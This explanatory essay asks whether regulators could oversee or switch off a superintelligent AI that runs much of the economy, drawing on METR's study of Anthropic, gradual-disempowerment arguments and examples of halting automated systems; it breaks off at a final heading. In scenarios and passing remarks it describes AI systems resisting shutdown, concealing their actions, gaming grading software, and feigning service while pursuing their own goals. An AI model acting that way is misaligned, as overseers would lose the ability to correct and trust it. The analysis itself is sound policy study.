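# Who could regulate superintelligent AI once it runs much of the economy

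## What situation does the question describe?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive task. As far as the public knows, no such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one. Governments regulate through people, such as inspectors who read files, experts who assess them and judges who issue orders. If a superintelligent system handled payments, freight, power dispatch and much else, those people would be supervising something more capable than they are, and their country could not easily do without it.

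The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that far outdoes people "in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at Go. How far a system must surpass people is partly a matter of choice. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a system to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires more. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and must need perhaps a tenth of the time. Most regulatory agencies employ less expertise than that. The paper reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for something much more modest, roughly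 the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. It also stresses that physical and computational limits would keep even a superintelligence from being all-knowing or all-powerful.

A superintelligent system might arrive abruptly, for a reason the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A regulator would have to make sure that this condition was met.

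Recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop, means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. People use the term both loosely and strictly, which causes a lot of confusion about whether it has started. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the strict sense, in which a system designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Genewein and colleagues also count partial forms, such as AI that curates training data for the next model. Partial forms already exist, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the strict form.

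The technological singularity has a mathematical meaning and a looser one. If capability C grows exponentially, dC/dt = kC, and each doubling takes the same time. If more capable AI also speeds up AI research, the growth rate rises with C. The simplest such case is dC/dt = kC², whose solution, C(t) = C₀/(1 − kC₀t), reaches infinity at the finite date t = 1/(kC₀). That date is the singularity in the mathematical sense. Real systems meet limits long before then, and growth slows into an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues accept this, but say that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. The looser meaning matters more to a regulator. A singularity-like transition is any period in which AI progress is too fast for institutions to adapt at their normal pace. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law could fall behind even if growth never becomes infinite.

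Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software, accounts or machines. For example, an agent can place an order that a chatbot could only recommend. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, so a well-aligned system can still do great harm if its users intend it.

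### Superiority, dependence, resistance

People who discuss a superintelligence that runs the economy usually make three assumptions: that the system outperforms its regulators (superiority), that the economy cannot do without it (dependence), and that it may act to prevent people from slowing or stopping it (resistance). Resistance here refers to the system's behavior, whether or not it has desires.

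An AI could be superintelligent without running much of the economy. In 2026, the models that did most to speed up work at the AI company Anthropic were unreleased ones that only its own staff used. Those models are not superintelligent, but a superintelligence could also spend its first months inside the company that made it. Switching it off during that time would hurt that company but hardly affect the wider economy.

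Dependence does not require superhuman AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one called "Big AI", in which agents make mistakes and still need human partners. In one ending of this scenario, a handful of firms nevertheless control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them.

Even a mediocre system can resist its makers' intentions. In the same group's "Plateau" scenario, where progress stalls, agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task. Such a system might also evade a shutdown command if training had rewarded something that shutdown interrupts. Its operators would probably notice, and could delete it without losing much.

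The combinations matter more than the single cases. If a system is superior and indispensable but perfectly obedient, the regulator's opponent is its owner, and the problem looks like an extreme form of monopoly. When a system is superior and resistant but nobody relies on it yet, the contest is technical, and the regulator can win it without harming the economy. The remedies also differ. Dependence calls for fallback capacity in the form of people, older systems or rival systems that can take over the work, but this does not help an official who cannot tell whether the system's advice is sound.

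### What a regulator has to be able to do

Any regulator must be able to see what the regulated party does, judge whether it is acceptable, intervene when it is not, and ensure that the intervention lasts. For example, a bank supervisor examines a bank's accounts, decides that the bank is insolvent, and closes it. The bank stays closed because another bank takes over its deposits and the old managers cannot reopen it under a new name.

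The system's superior intelligence mainly makes its work harder for regulators to judge. The economy's dependence on the system makes it harder to intervene, since an official who stops it also stops the payments it handles. If the system resists regulation, it may conceal what it does and work around orders. Rapid development makes all these problems worse, because a sound judgement about last spring's model may be of little use in assessing this autumn's.

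An inspection in 2026 shows that, even in an easy case, an inspector can have much more of one of these abilities than another. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal research from 12 August to 29 October, with the company's consent. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute data and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. The public saw much less, because Anthropic had the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also hard to judge, because it had several plausible readings and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

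In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to order anything, so the review did not test whether an order would be obeyed. All this concerned a cooperative company and models well short of superintelligence.

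### Fast or slow, one or many, and for whom

Özcan and colleagues arrange their scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. At the fast end, in "Take-off", companies automate their own research from 2026, and by 2028 AI runs nearly autonomous research pipelines while people keep oversight roles. Regulators would then have to work with the laws and staff they already have. At the slow end, businesses need years to fit AI into complex processes, and officials can learn from each failure. But dependence on AI can also build up without anyone having decided on it, leaving no clear moment to act. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state simply because AI replaces them there, a process that writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment.

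AI systems are hard to count. Genewein and colleagues write that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies that share what they learn, or that many different specialists might compete in something like a market. With a single system, the regulator has only one system to give orders to, but no rival can take over the work when it stops. Many systems offer substitutes, but a rule must then reach all of them. In another ending by Özcan and colleagues, "Decentralised Mayhem", a company publishes a capable model for anyone to download, a research group strips out its safeguards, and uncensored copies spread that nobody can recall.

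The situation also depends on whose purposes the system serves. If it serves its owners, a regulator needs power over the owners. If it serves the public, people may be tempted to let it govern, as they do in one ending of "Take-off", where machines lead the government amid abundance. In the other ending, the systems only pretend to serve humanity while pursuing their own goals. Both endings branch off from the same storyline, so an official living through the shared part could not tell from good behaviour alone which was coming. This is troubling because regulators ordinarily rely on good behaviour when deciding what to trust.

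### How near is it in late 2026?

Some prominent people say superintelligence is already here. Elon Musk said so on 22 November and welcomed readers to the singularity. He named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, preferred to say superintelligence was "arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

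AI systems' measured abilities are impressive but uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that by late 2026 they had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, with a formally checkable proof. An Anthropic researcher announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself, but this is unconfirmed. But general-purpose systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects and state falsehoods, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as cited by Outlook India. They also cannot evade monitoring and resist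 shutdown well enough for humans to lose control of them.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on self-improvement. METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark index behind the estimate gives 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

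There are reasons to doubt those numbers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Staff claimed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to twelve times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and speeding up one person doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would halt progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in the finding.

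People still run the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI has rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" in AI self-improvement, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Both reports fit the pattern, but a personal blog is weak evidence for them.

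Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's numbers. The AI Futures Project now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had put his median for the AI researcher at about 2030. The group's record of revisions is a reason for caution. In December 2025 its revised model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly forward, but the group then moved them by years in response to one study of one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi, who shares the group's alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher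 in 2027 at somewhat under even, and thinks some people now wrongly treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Others expect superintelligence to arrive slowly or not at all. Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. One from 2022 had a median of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and more recent surveys point to about 2040 for AGI. In a 2017 survey, half of the machine-learning researchers who responded thought the intelligence-explosion argument unlikely to be broadly correct. These polls are old for such a fast-moving field, and the 2017 survey predates the current kind of AI system, so they are weaker evidence than they once were. The objection that each advance may require exponentially more effort than the one before has held up better. If that is true, AI's help with research may only keep progress from slowing. Genewein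 and colleagues take this objection seriously and allow that the current approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade. They also allow for Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and a pace to which societies can adapt.

AI would keep getting cheaper even if its capabilities stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload drops fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight, and just under $1,000 in ten. At those prices, firms could rely heavily on AI even if no system ever outperformed the people who regulate it.

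## How could AI come to run much of the economy?

AI could come to run much of the economy through a long series of separate business decisions, each of which seems to a manager like a sensible way to save time or money.

A wholesaler of spare parts might start by having an AI system draft its orders, which a buyer corrects and sends. She rarely changes anything, so the firm lets the system place orders under $500 on its own, and a year later orders under $5,000. The suppliers start using AI agents too, and soon the agents on both sides settle prices and delivery dates. Then the buyer retires and the firm doesn't replace her. The firm still owns the system and may overrule it, but nobody on staff knows which suppliers are reliable or what a fair price would be.

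### What a human check costs

The most important step toward AI running much of the economy is the removal of human approval, which a firm would do to save time and money. Suppose a task has ten steps, an AI system needs one minute for each, and a person needs 20 minutes to review the work. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each review costs $20.

| When a person reviews | Time per task | Tasks in an eight-hour day, one after another | Cost of review per task |
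|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 210 minutes | about 2 | $200 |
| Once, at the end | 30 minutes | 16 | $20 |
| Never | 10 minutes | 48 | $0 |

The firm should keep the review if it costs less than the loss it prevents on an average task. That loss is the chance that a task contains a serious error, times the share of such errors that the reviewer catches in time, times the loss from an error that gets through. If each step goes wrong one time in a thousand, about 1 per cent of tasks contain an error. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, the $20 final review is worth keeping only if an error costs more than $2,500. A firm that sends out marketing emails would therefore drop the review, while a firm that wires large payments would keep it.

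If making customers wait another 20 minutes costs the firm an average of $30 in profit per task, c rises to $50 and the break-even loss to $6,250. Reviewing every step costs $180 more than one review at the end, which is worthwhile only if a final review would come too late, for instance because step four sends money that the firm can't get back. In practice, a firm would probably put one review just before that step.

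Better AI weakens the case for review in two ways. If the system makes a tenth as many errors, the loss from an error must reach $25,000, rather than $2,500, before review is worth its cost. If the system becomes ten times faster, the task takes one minute without review instead of ten, but the final review still takes 20 minutes. A firm that reviews its work then takes 21 times as long as a rival that doesn't, up from three times as long.

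The firm also counts only the losses it bears. If it pays for a fifth of the damage and strangers pay for the rest, it will drop the review unless an error does more than $12,500 of damage in total. A regulator could bring that threshold back down to $2,500 by making the firm liable for the whole loss.

As a compromise, a firm could check a sample of tasks. Reviewing one in 20 adds an average of $1 and one minute per task. This would show the firm if its system had started to make a new kind of mistake, though most individual mistakes would get through. The firm would no longer approve each decision, but it would still have some idea of what it was approving in bulk.

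### When the other side is also a machine

A firm can choose its own pace only as long as its trading partners tolerate it. If a supplier's agent offers a price that expires after 30 seconds, a buyer whose review takes 20 minutes can't accept it. The buyer's manager may therefore drop the review even if they think it is worthwhile.

Trade between automated firms can also produce results that neither firm intended. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon priced copies of the same biology book by simple formulas. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because it didn't have a copy and planned to buy one if somebody ordered. Each formula was reasonable by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent with each round of updates, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped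 in. This was harmless because the price was absurd and nobody had to buy the book. People would find it much harder to notice if thousands of capable agents drifted 5 per cent away from what their owners wanted.

### Losing the skill to take over again

A firm that stops doing work by hand gradually loses the ability to do it. Suppose 100 people can run a freight network by hand, 50 are enough to keep it going, and 10 per cent of those remaining leave each year without being replaced. After five years 59 are left, and after seven years 48. The firm cannot tell from the network's daily performance that it has too few people left, because the AI system is doing the work.

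The people who stay may also get worse at the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but we would expect a fall if doctors need practice to keep their skills.

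The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks whole populations could lose skills in this way. Forecasts usually compare AI with a fixed human benchmark, but Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that human ability may fall. People who expect to lose to AI have less reason to spend years learning a skill, and beginners have fewer accomplished people to learn from. AI could then overtake human workers partly because the workers had become less able. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case, and a drop in one measure at four hospitals is far too little evidence to establish it.

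### Ball's argument from competition

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, has made the best-known version of the argument that competition will push people out. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (November 2026), written in his own name rather than the company's, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods, all better than rival firms in which people work with AI. If human involvement only slows such a firm down, its owners and managers have a strong reason to take their "hands off the wheel". If this happens throughout the world economy, people give up their leading role in commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

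Ball's argument depends on the condition that people *only* slow the firm down. In the review example, this means that p × d × L has fallen below c for nearly every decision the firm makes. That is already plausible for a routine order, but much less so for a decision to build a factory, where 20 minutes is negligible and an error may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The condition holds for such decisions only if AI is so reliable, or people are so bad at judging its work, that human review adds nothing. Present systems don't meet that condition, though a superintelligent one might well do so.

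OpenAI executive Dean Ball thinks many people in the industry privately expect AI to sideline humans, an outcome he does not want. He calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said it was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Being Against Handoverism*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disavows this consensus. It also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who believes that organisations converge on speeding up the AI transition and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals. A shared intuition among people who build AI is poor evidence that something is inevitable. But these people also decide how quickly to delegate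 to AI, so they may help bring the outcome about if they believe resistance is pointless.

### Why states and markets have served people

Losing a leading role in commerce would matter less if governments and markets still looked after people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that they might not. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't work without them. Firms have to attract workers. States need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and enough consent that these people turn up and pay. If AI can do the work, people lose their implicit influence, and their explicit influence may turn out to have depended on it.

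Ball made the same point in historical terms in *These Parchment Barriers* in August 2026. He wrote that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, because rulers needed soldiers and police to serve and workers to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers and police, revenue from data centres could replace the workers' taxes, and AI could run most of the bureaucracy. A government would then no longer need to bargain with society as a whole.

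Oil states partly support this argument. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, as the argument predicts. But they also pay for generous public services. Norway, which began finding large offshore oil fields in 1969, has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. So a state that stops needing its people's taxes doesn't necessarily stop serving them, and its existing institutions seem to matter a great deal. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because Norway and the Gulf monarchies still need people to staff their armies and offices, and a state run by AI might not.

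Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others. Normally, the economy, the state and culture can correct one another. Voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes the firms responsible, and journalists can shame both. But if AI-run firms came to supply most of the tax revenue, the government would have reason to write rules that suit them, and the firms could afford to lobby for more. Meanwhile, people would get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI, which would affect what they think the government should do about AI. Each area would lose some of its power to correct the others just when they need correcting. This could happen without a coup, an AI system that wants power, or any single decision that people could have refused.

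*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic risk as a causal chain: AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, it displaces people from paying jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The last step is the weakest, because whether displaced workers go hungry depends on who owns the machines and what the state redistributes. For that reason, much of the remedy the paper proposes is to manage how AI enters society and ensure that people's needs are met.

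### Who gains, and who stops paying attention

Carvalho worries more about the people who own the AI than about the AI itself. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The exemptions give these companies an advantage in buying other firms, and they absorb energy, logistics and other industries into what he calls an "AI black hole". They also become partners of the state, because their systems matter to national security. A company in that position could threaten a country with the equivalent of a national strike by refusing it access. Since the owners would no longer depend on other people's labour, they would have little reason to support public education or a basic income.

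This depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies, as Carvalho acknowledges. If capable models are cheap and anyone can download them, no single firm can cut off a country's access to AI. The number of suppliers therefore matters as much to a regulator as the amount of work AI does. An economy that gave nine-tenths of its office work to AI from 50 competing suppliers could be safer from this threat than one that gave a third to AI from a single company.

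Governments could in principle see all this coming, but Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that they won't act on it, because they habitually deal with visible crises before slow structural dangers. In his account, AI systems choose which information reaches officials and favour whatever attracts attention. Emergencies use up the budget, and the analysts who worked on long-term risks are moved to crisis teams or leave. As the institution's own ability to judge declines, it delegates more to AI, which weakens that ability further. Below a critical level, recovery requires more resources than the institution is willing to commit. The AI's recommendations then determine what is decided, even though people still vote and officials still sign.

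In Sahoo's simulation, institutions cross that threshold after 15 to 20 years. The usual remedies, such as registers where people can contest decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, extend this to 25 to 35 years. He concludes that they delay the outcome but don't prevent it.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The model starts in a world that already has AGI. It treats human deliberation as a cost that institutions try to cut, and it assumes that they will not pay to rebuild lost expertise because spending on crises and AI always offers a better immediate return. These assumptions nearly guarantee a steady decline, so the simulation mainly adds dates. But governments sometimes pay to maintain capacity they hope never to use, such as strategic oil reserves and peacetime armies. Sahoo's own proposals rely on this willingness. He wants constitutionally protected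 budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over certain major decisions even when that is slower. If governments can adopt those measures, the decline isn't inevitable. The paper's dates deserve little weight, but its feedback loop is useful and is plausible with much less advanced AI than the model assumes.

### How far has it gone?

A firm *uses* AI if AI does some of its work, and *depends* on AI if it couldn't carry on for long without it. AI *controls* a decision if the decision takes effect without a person approving it and nobody checks it in practice. Dependence and control need not go together. Airlines and mobile networks depend on satellite navigation signals, but the satellites don't decide anything. A hedge fund may let a program trade without approval and lose only some profit if it switches the program off.

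Statistics on AI mostly measure whether firms use it. When the US Census Bureau began asking firms in September 2023 whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, 3.7 per cent said yes, and by early August 2025 the share was 9.7 per cent. The Bureau has since broadened the question to cover any business function, so its later, higher figures aren't directly comparable. The survey counts a firm where one person asks a chatbot for help the same as a firm that AI practically runs.

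Surveys of larger companies find much higher use of AI, but not of agents, which shows that companies can use AI widely without delegating much work to it. In McKinsey's global survey of mid-2025, 88 per cent of respondents said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Only 23 per cent said it was scaling up agents anywhere, and the share did not exceed 10 per cent in any single function. About 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit. The survey is more than a year old and agents have improved since, so the share of organisations scaling them up is probably higher now.

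Output has also grown less than this activity might suggest. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the records showed no measurable effect on their earnings or hours. One reason may be the time people spend reviewing AI work. In the earlier example with a final review, making the AI ten times faster shortened the task only from 30 minutes to 21, because the reviewer still needed 20 minutes. The Danish study covers chatbots in 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how agents affect output today.

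Control is the hardest to measure and matters most here. The Census question and McKinsey's figures don't measure how many decisions take effect without a person's approval, or how long a firm could keep operating if its AI stopped. Even for AI companies, the public relies mostly on voluntary disclosures, such as METR's study of Anthropic. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to obtain regular reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have automated. Similar reports from banks, grid operators and freight companies would be better evidence of dependence on AI than any current adoption survey.

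### Would owners, customers or bottlenecks prevent it?

Machines can't own companies in any major economy. Shareholders appoint directors, directors can dismiss managers, and all of them could order an AI system to stop. This differs from a seizure of power, and a government can still find somebody to hold responsible. But these powers can be hard to use. An owner who restores human review while rivals do without it loses business, and one who has let the skilled staff go may have nobody to do the reviewing. The objection that owners keep legal control is strongest where they can act together. If a law required every payment firm to keep a human check before large transfers, the careful firm would no longer be at a disadvantage. The objection doesn't answer Carvalho, whose scenario is frightening because the owners keep control.

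Firms' need for customers may not preserve most people's influence over the economy. Some argue that it would, because households buy roughly two-thirds of what the US economy produces, so an economy that impoverished them would destroy its own market. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, accordingly see a wealth tax and a basic income as ways to keep demand up if AI causes mass unemployment. But if income moves from wages to the owners of AI, purchasing power will move with it, and firms will produce more of what those owners want and more of the chips, power stations and data centres that AI-run firms buy from one another. Nothing in economics implies that total output must collapse when most people's share of it does. Carvalho thinks it might, and expects GDP to shrink in his worst case, which would hurt the owners too but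 wouldn't restore anyone else's influence. In a milder case, where people keep their incomes, their choices would still steer what firms produce, but would have little effect on how AI systems make the decisions behind it, which customers never see.

Bottlenecks are the best reason to expect a slow transition. Firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve, customers have to trust the product, and infrastructure such as cables has to be built. O'Neill and colleagues explain that economists who forecast small gains from AI, a few per cent of GDP over a decade, assume that such frictions and limited demand will hold it back. Those who forecast explosive growth assume AGI and recursive self-improvement. The low forecasts are also based on the abilities of models around the level of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of a superintelligence.

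*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair point, because if progress stalled at the level of today's agents, states would still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and most of the political argument would fail. The argument about business would hold up better, since AI would still get cheaper.

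Firms can remove some bottlenecks more easily than others. A firm can't change how long concrete takes to set or waive a law that requires a doctor's signature, but it can drop its own human review. As the rest of its work speeds up, that review accounts for more of the remaining delay, which gives the firm more reason to cut it. Some human bottlenecks are therefore likely to disappear first where they provided oversight.

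## Could a system the economy depends on be switched off?

The company that hosts an AI system can switch it off by refusing to answer requests, and a government can order the company to do so. If the system doesn't resist, neither step gets technically harder as the economy comes to rely on it, but a shutdown would do more damage. An official might therefore never dare to stop the system that clears a country's payments, even if she would readily stop a chatbot and has the same legal power over both.

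David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1905, when few people owned one, but nobody could foresee the smog and sprawl. By 1960 the harm was obvious, but millions of people lived where they couldn't get to work without driving.

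With cars, people at least learned more as they lost leverage. With AI they may not, because developers keep replacing their models.

### What a week's halt would cost

Suppose AI supports 30 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's. That is $9 trillion of output a year, so a week's halt would cost about $173 billion if nothing replaced the AI. Suppose also that officials suspect the system is about to cause a $1 trillion loss, which a week's halt would prevent. The expected loss exceeds the cost of the halt only if the chance of the loss is above about 17 per cent ($173 billion divided by $1 trillion). An official who weighs only expected costs should therefore let the system run even if she thinks the loss has a one-in-seven chance of happening.

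Fallback capacity makes a halt much less costly. If people, older software or rival systems can replace 80 per cent of the lost output, the halt costs about $35 billion and the threshold falls to about 3.5 per cent.

| Share of the economy that AI supports | Cost of a week's halt, no fallback | Chance of loss that justifies a halt, no fallback | Same, with 80% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $17 billion | 1.7% | 0.35% |
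| 10% | $58 billion | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | $173 billion | 17% | 3.5% |
| 60% | $346 billion | 35% | 6.9% |

As an economy delegates more work to AI, it is likely to move down this table and lose its fallback capacity at the same time. If AI's share rises from 3 to 30 per cent while an 80 per cent fallback disappears, the threshold rises from 0.35 to 17 per cent, about fiftyfold.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, the threshold without fallback falls from 17 to 1.7 per cent. If the halt has only a 50 per cent chance of preventing the loss, the threshold doubles to 35 per cent. A six-week halt would cost more than the $1 trillion it is meant to save, so no probability would justify it. The example also assumes that the economy loses exactly the output that AI supports. The loss would be smaller if some of that output were only delayed,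 but it could also be much larger. Americans spend only about 2 per cent of national income on electricity, yet a week without it would cost far more than 2 per cent of a week's output. For a system that handles payments or power, $173 billion is probably too low an estimate.

Real officials would probably hesitate to order a shutdown even above the threshold. They can't tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and the public would see the cost of a halt but not the disaster it prevented. The operator knows this too. If a regulator finds a 10 per cent risk and demands repairs, the operator can delay, because both sides know that a shutdown isn't worth it. The regulator therefore also loses some of its power to obtain small repairs.

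### Banks, trading halts and a bad software update

Bank regulators call this problem "too big to fail". A bank is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it. Its lenders expect the rescue, so they charge it less interest and worry less about the risks it takes.

The American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008, and lenders sharply cut back on credit. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. In October Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue fund, from which the Treasury put about $245 billion into banks. The Treasury eventually got back more than it had put in, but after Lehman it could hardly threaten to let another large financial firm fail.

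A 2010 law made large American banks write resolution plans, which explain how authorities could wind them down without a bailout. In 2016 regulators found the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible and made those banks improve them. Switzerland had similar rules and a plan for Credit Suisse. When confidence in the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend, with state guarantees. They judged the planned resolution too risky for the markets, which shows that officials may not use a plan even when they have one.

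The comparison with banks is too optimistic about rescues. When a government rescues a bank, it keeps the bank's services running and replaces its capital or its managers. This works because a failing bank mostly lacks money or trust, and a central bank can create money. If an AI model is itself dangerous, new owners and more capital won't make it safe. However, a shutdown is easier to reverse for an AI model than for a bank. A company can switch the model back on unchanged, while a bank that closes for a week will probably never reopen because its depositors will flee.

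Stock exchanges stop automated systems routinely. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and regained most of the loss within the hour. A large automated sell order had set off a chain of selling, much of it by other programs. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Under the rules that followed, US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent. They did so four times in March 2020.

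These halts do little harm because most trades can wait 15 minutes, and they are easy to impose because all trades pass through a few exchanges. A hospital or a power grid can't wait, and the actions of an AI system that runs a supply chain don't all pass through a single exchange. Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China dropped a new trading halt within days of introducing it, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it took effect. Firms that expected an AI halt might likewise rush to complete whatever they could before it began.

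The CrowdStrike outage is the best recent example of software stopping without warning. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Microsoft, these were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers couldn't start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

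An AI halt could go better than the CrowdStrike outage, because a regulator can announce it and stop one function at a time, but it could also go much worse. CrowdStrike's software only protected the computers. The people who used them still knew how to check in a passenger or admit a patient, so they could go back to work once technicians had repaired the machines. If an AI system had been doing that work for years, there might be no staff to take it over.

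### What people stopped in 2026

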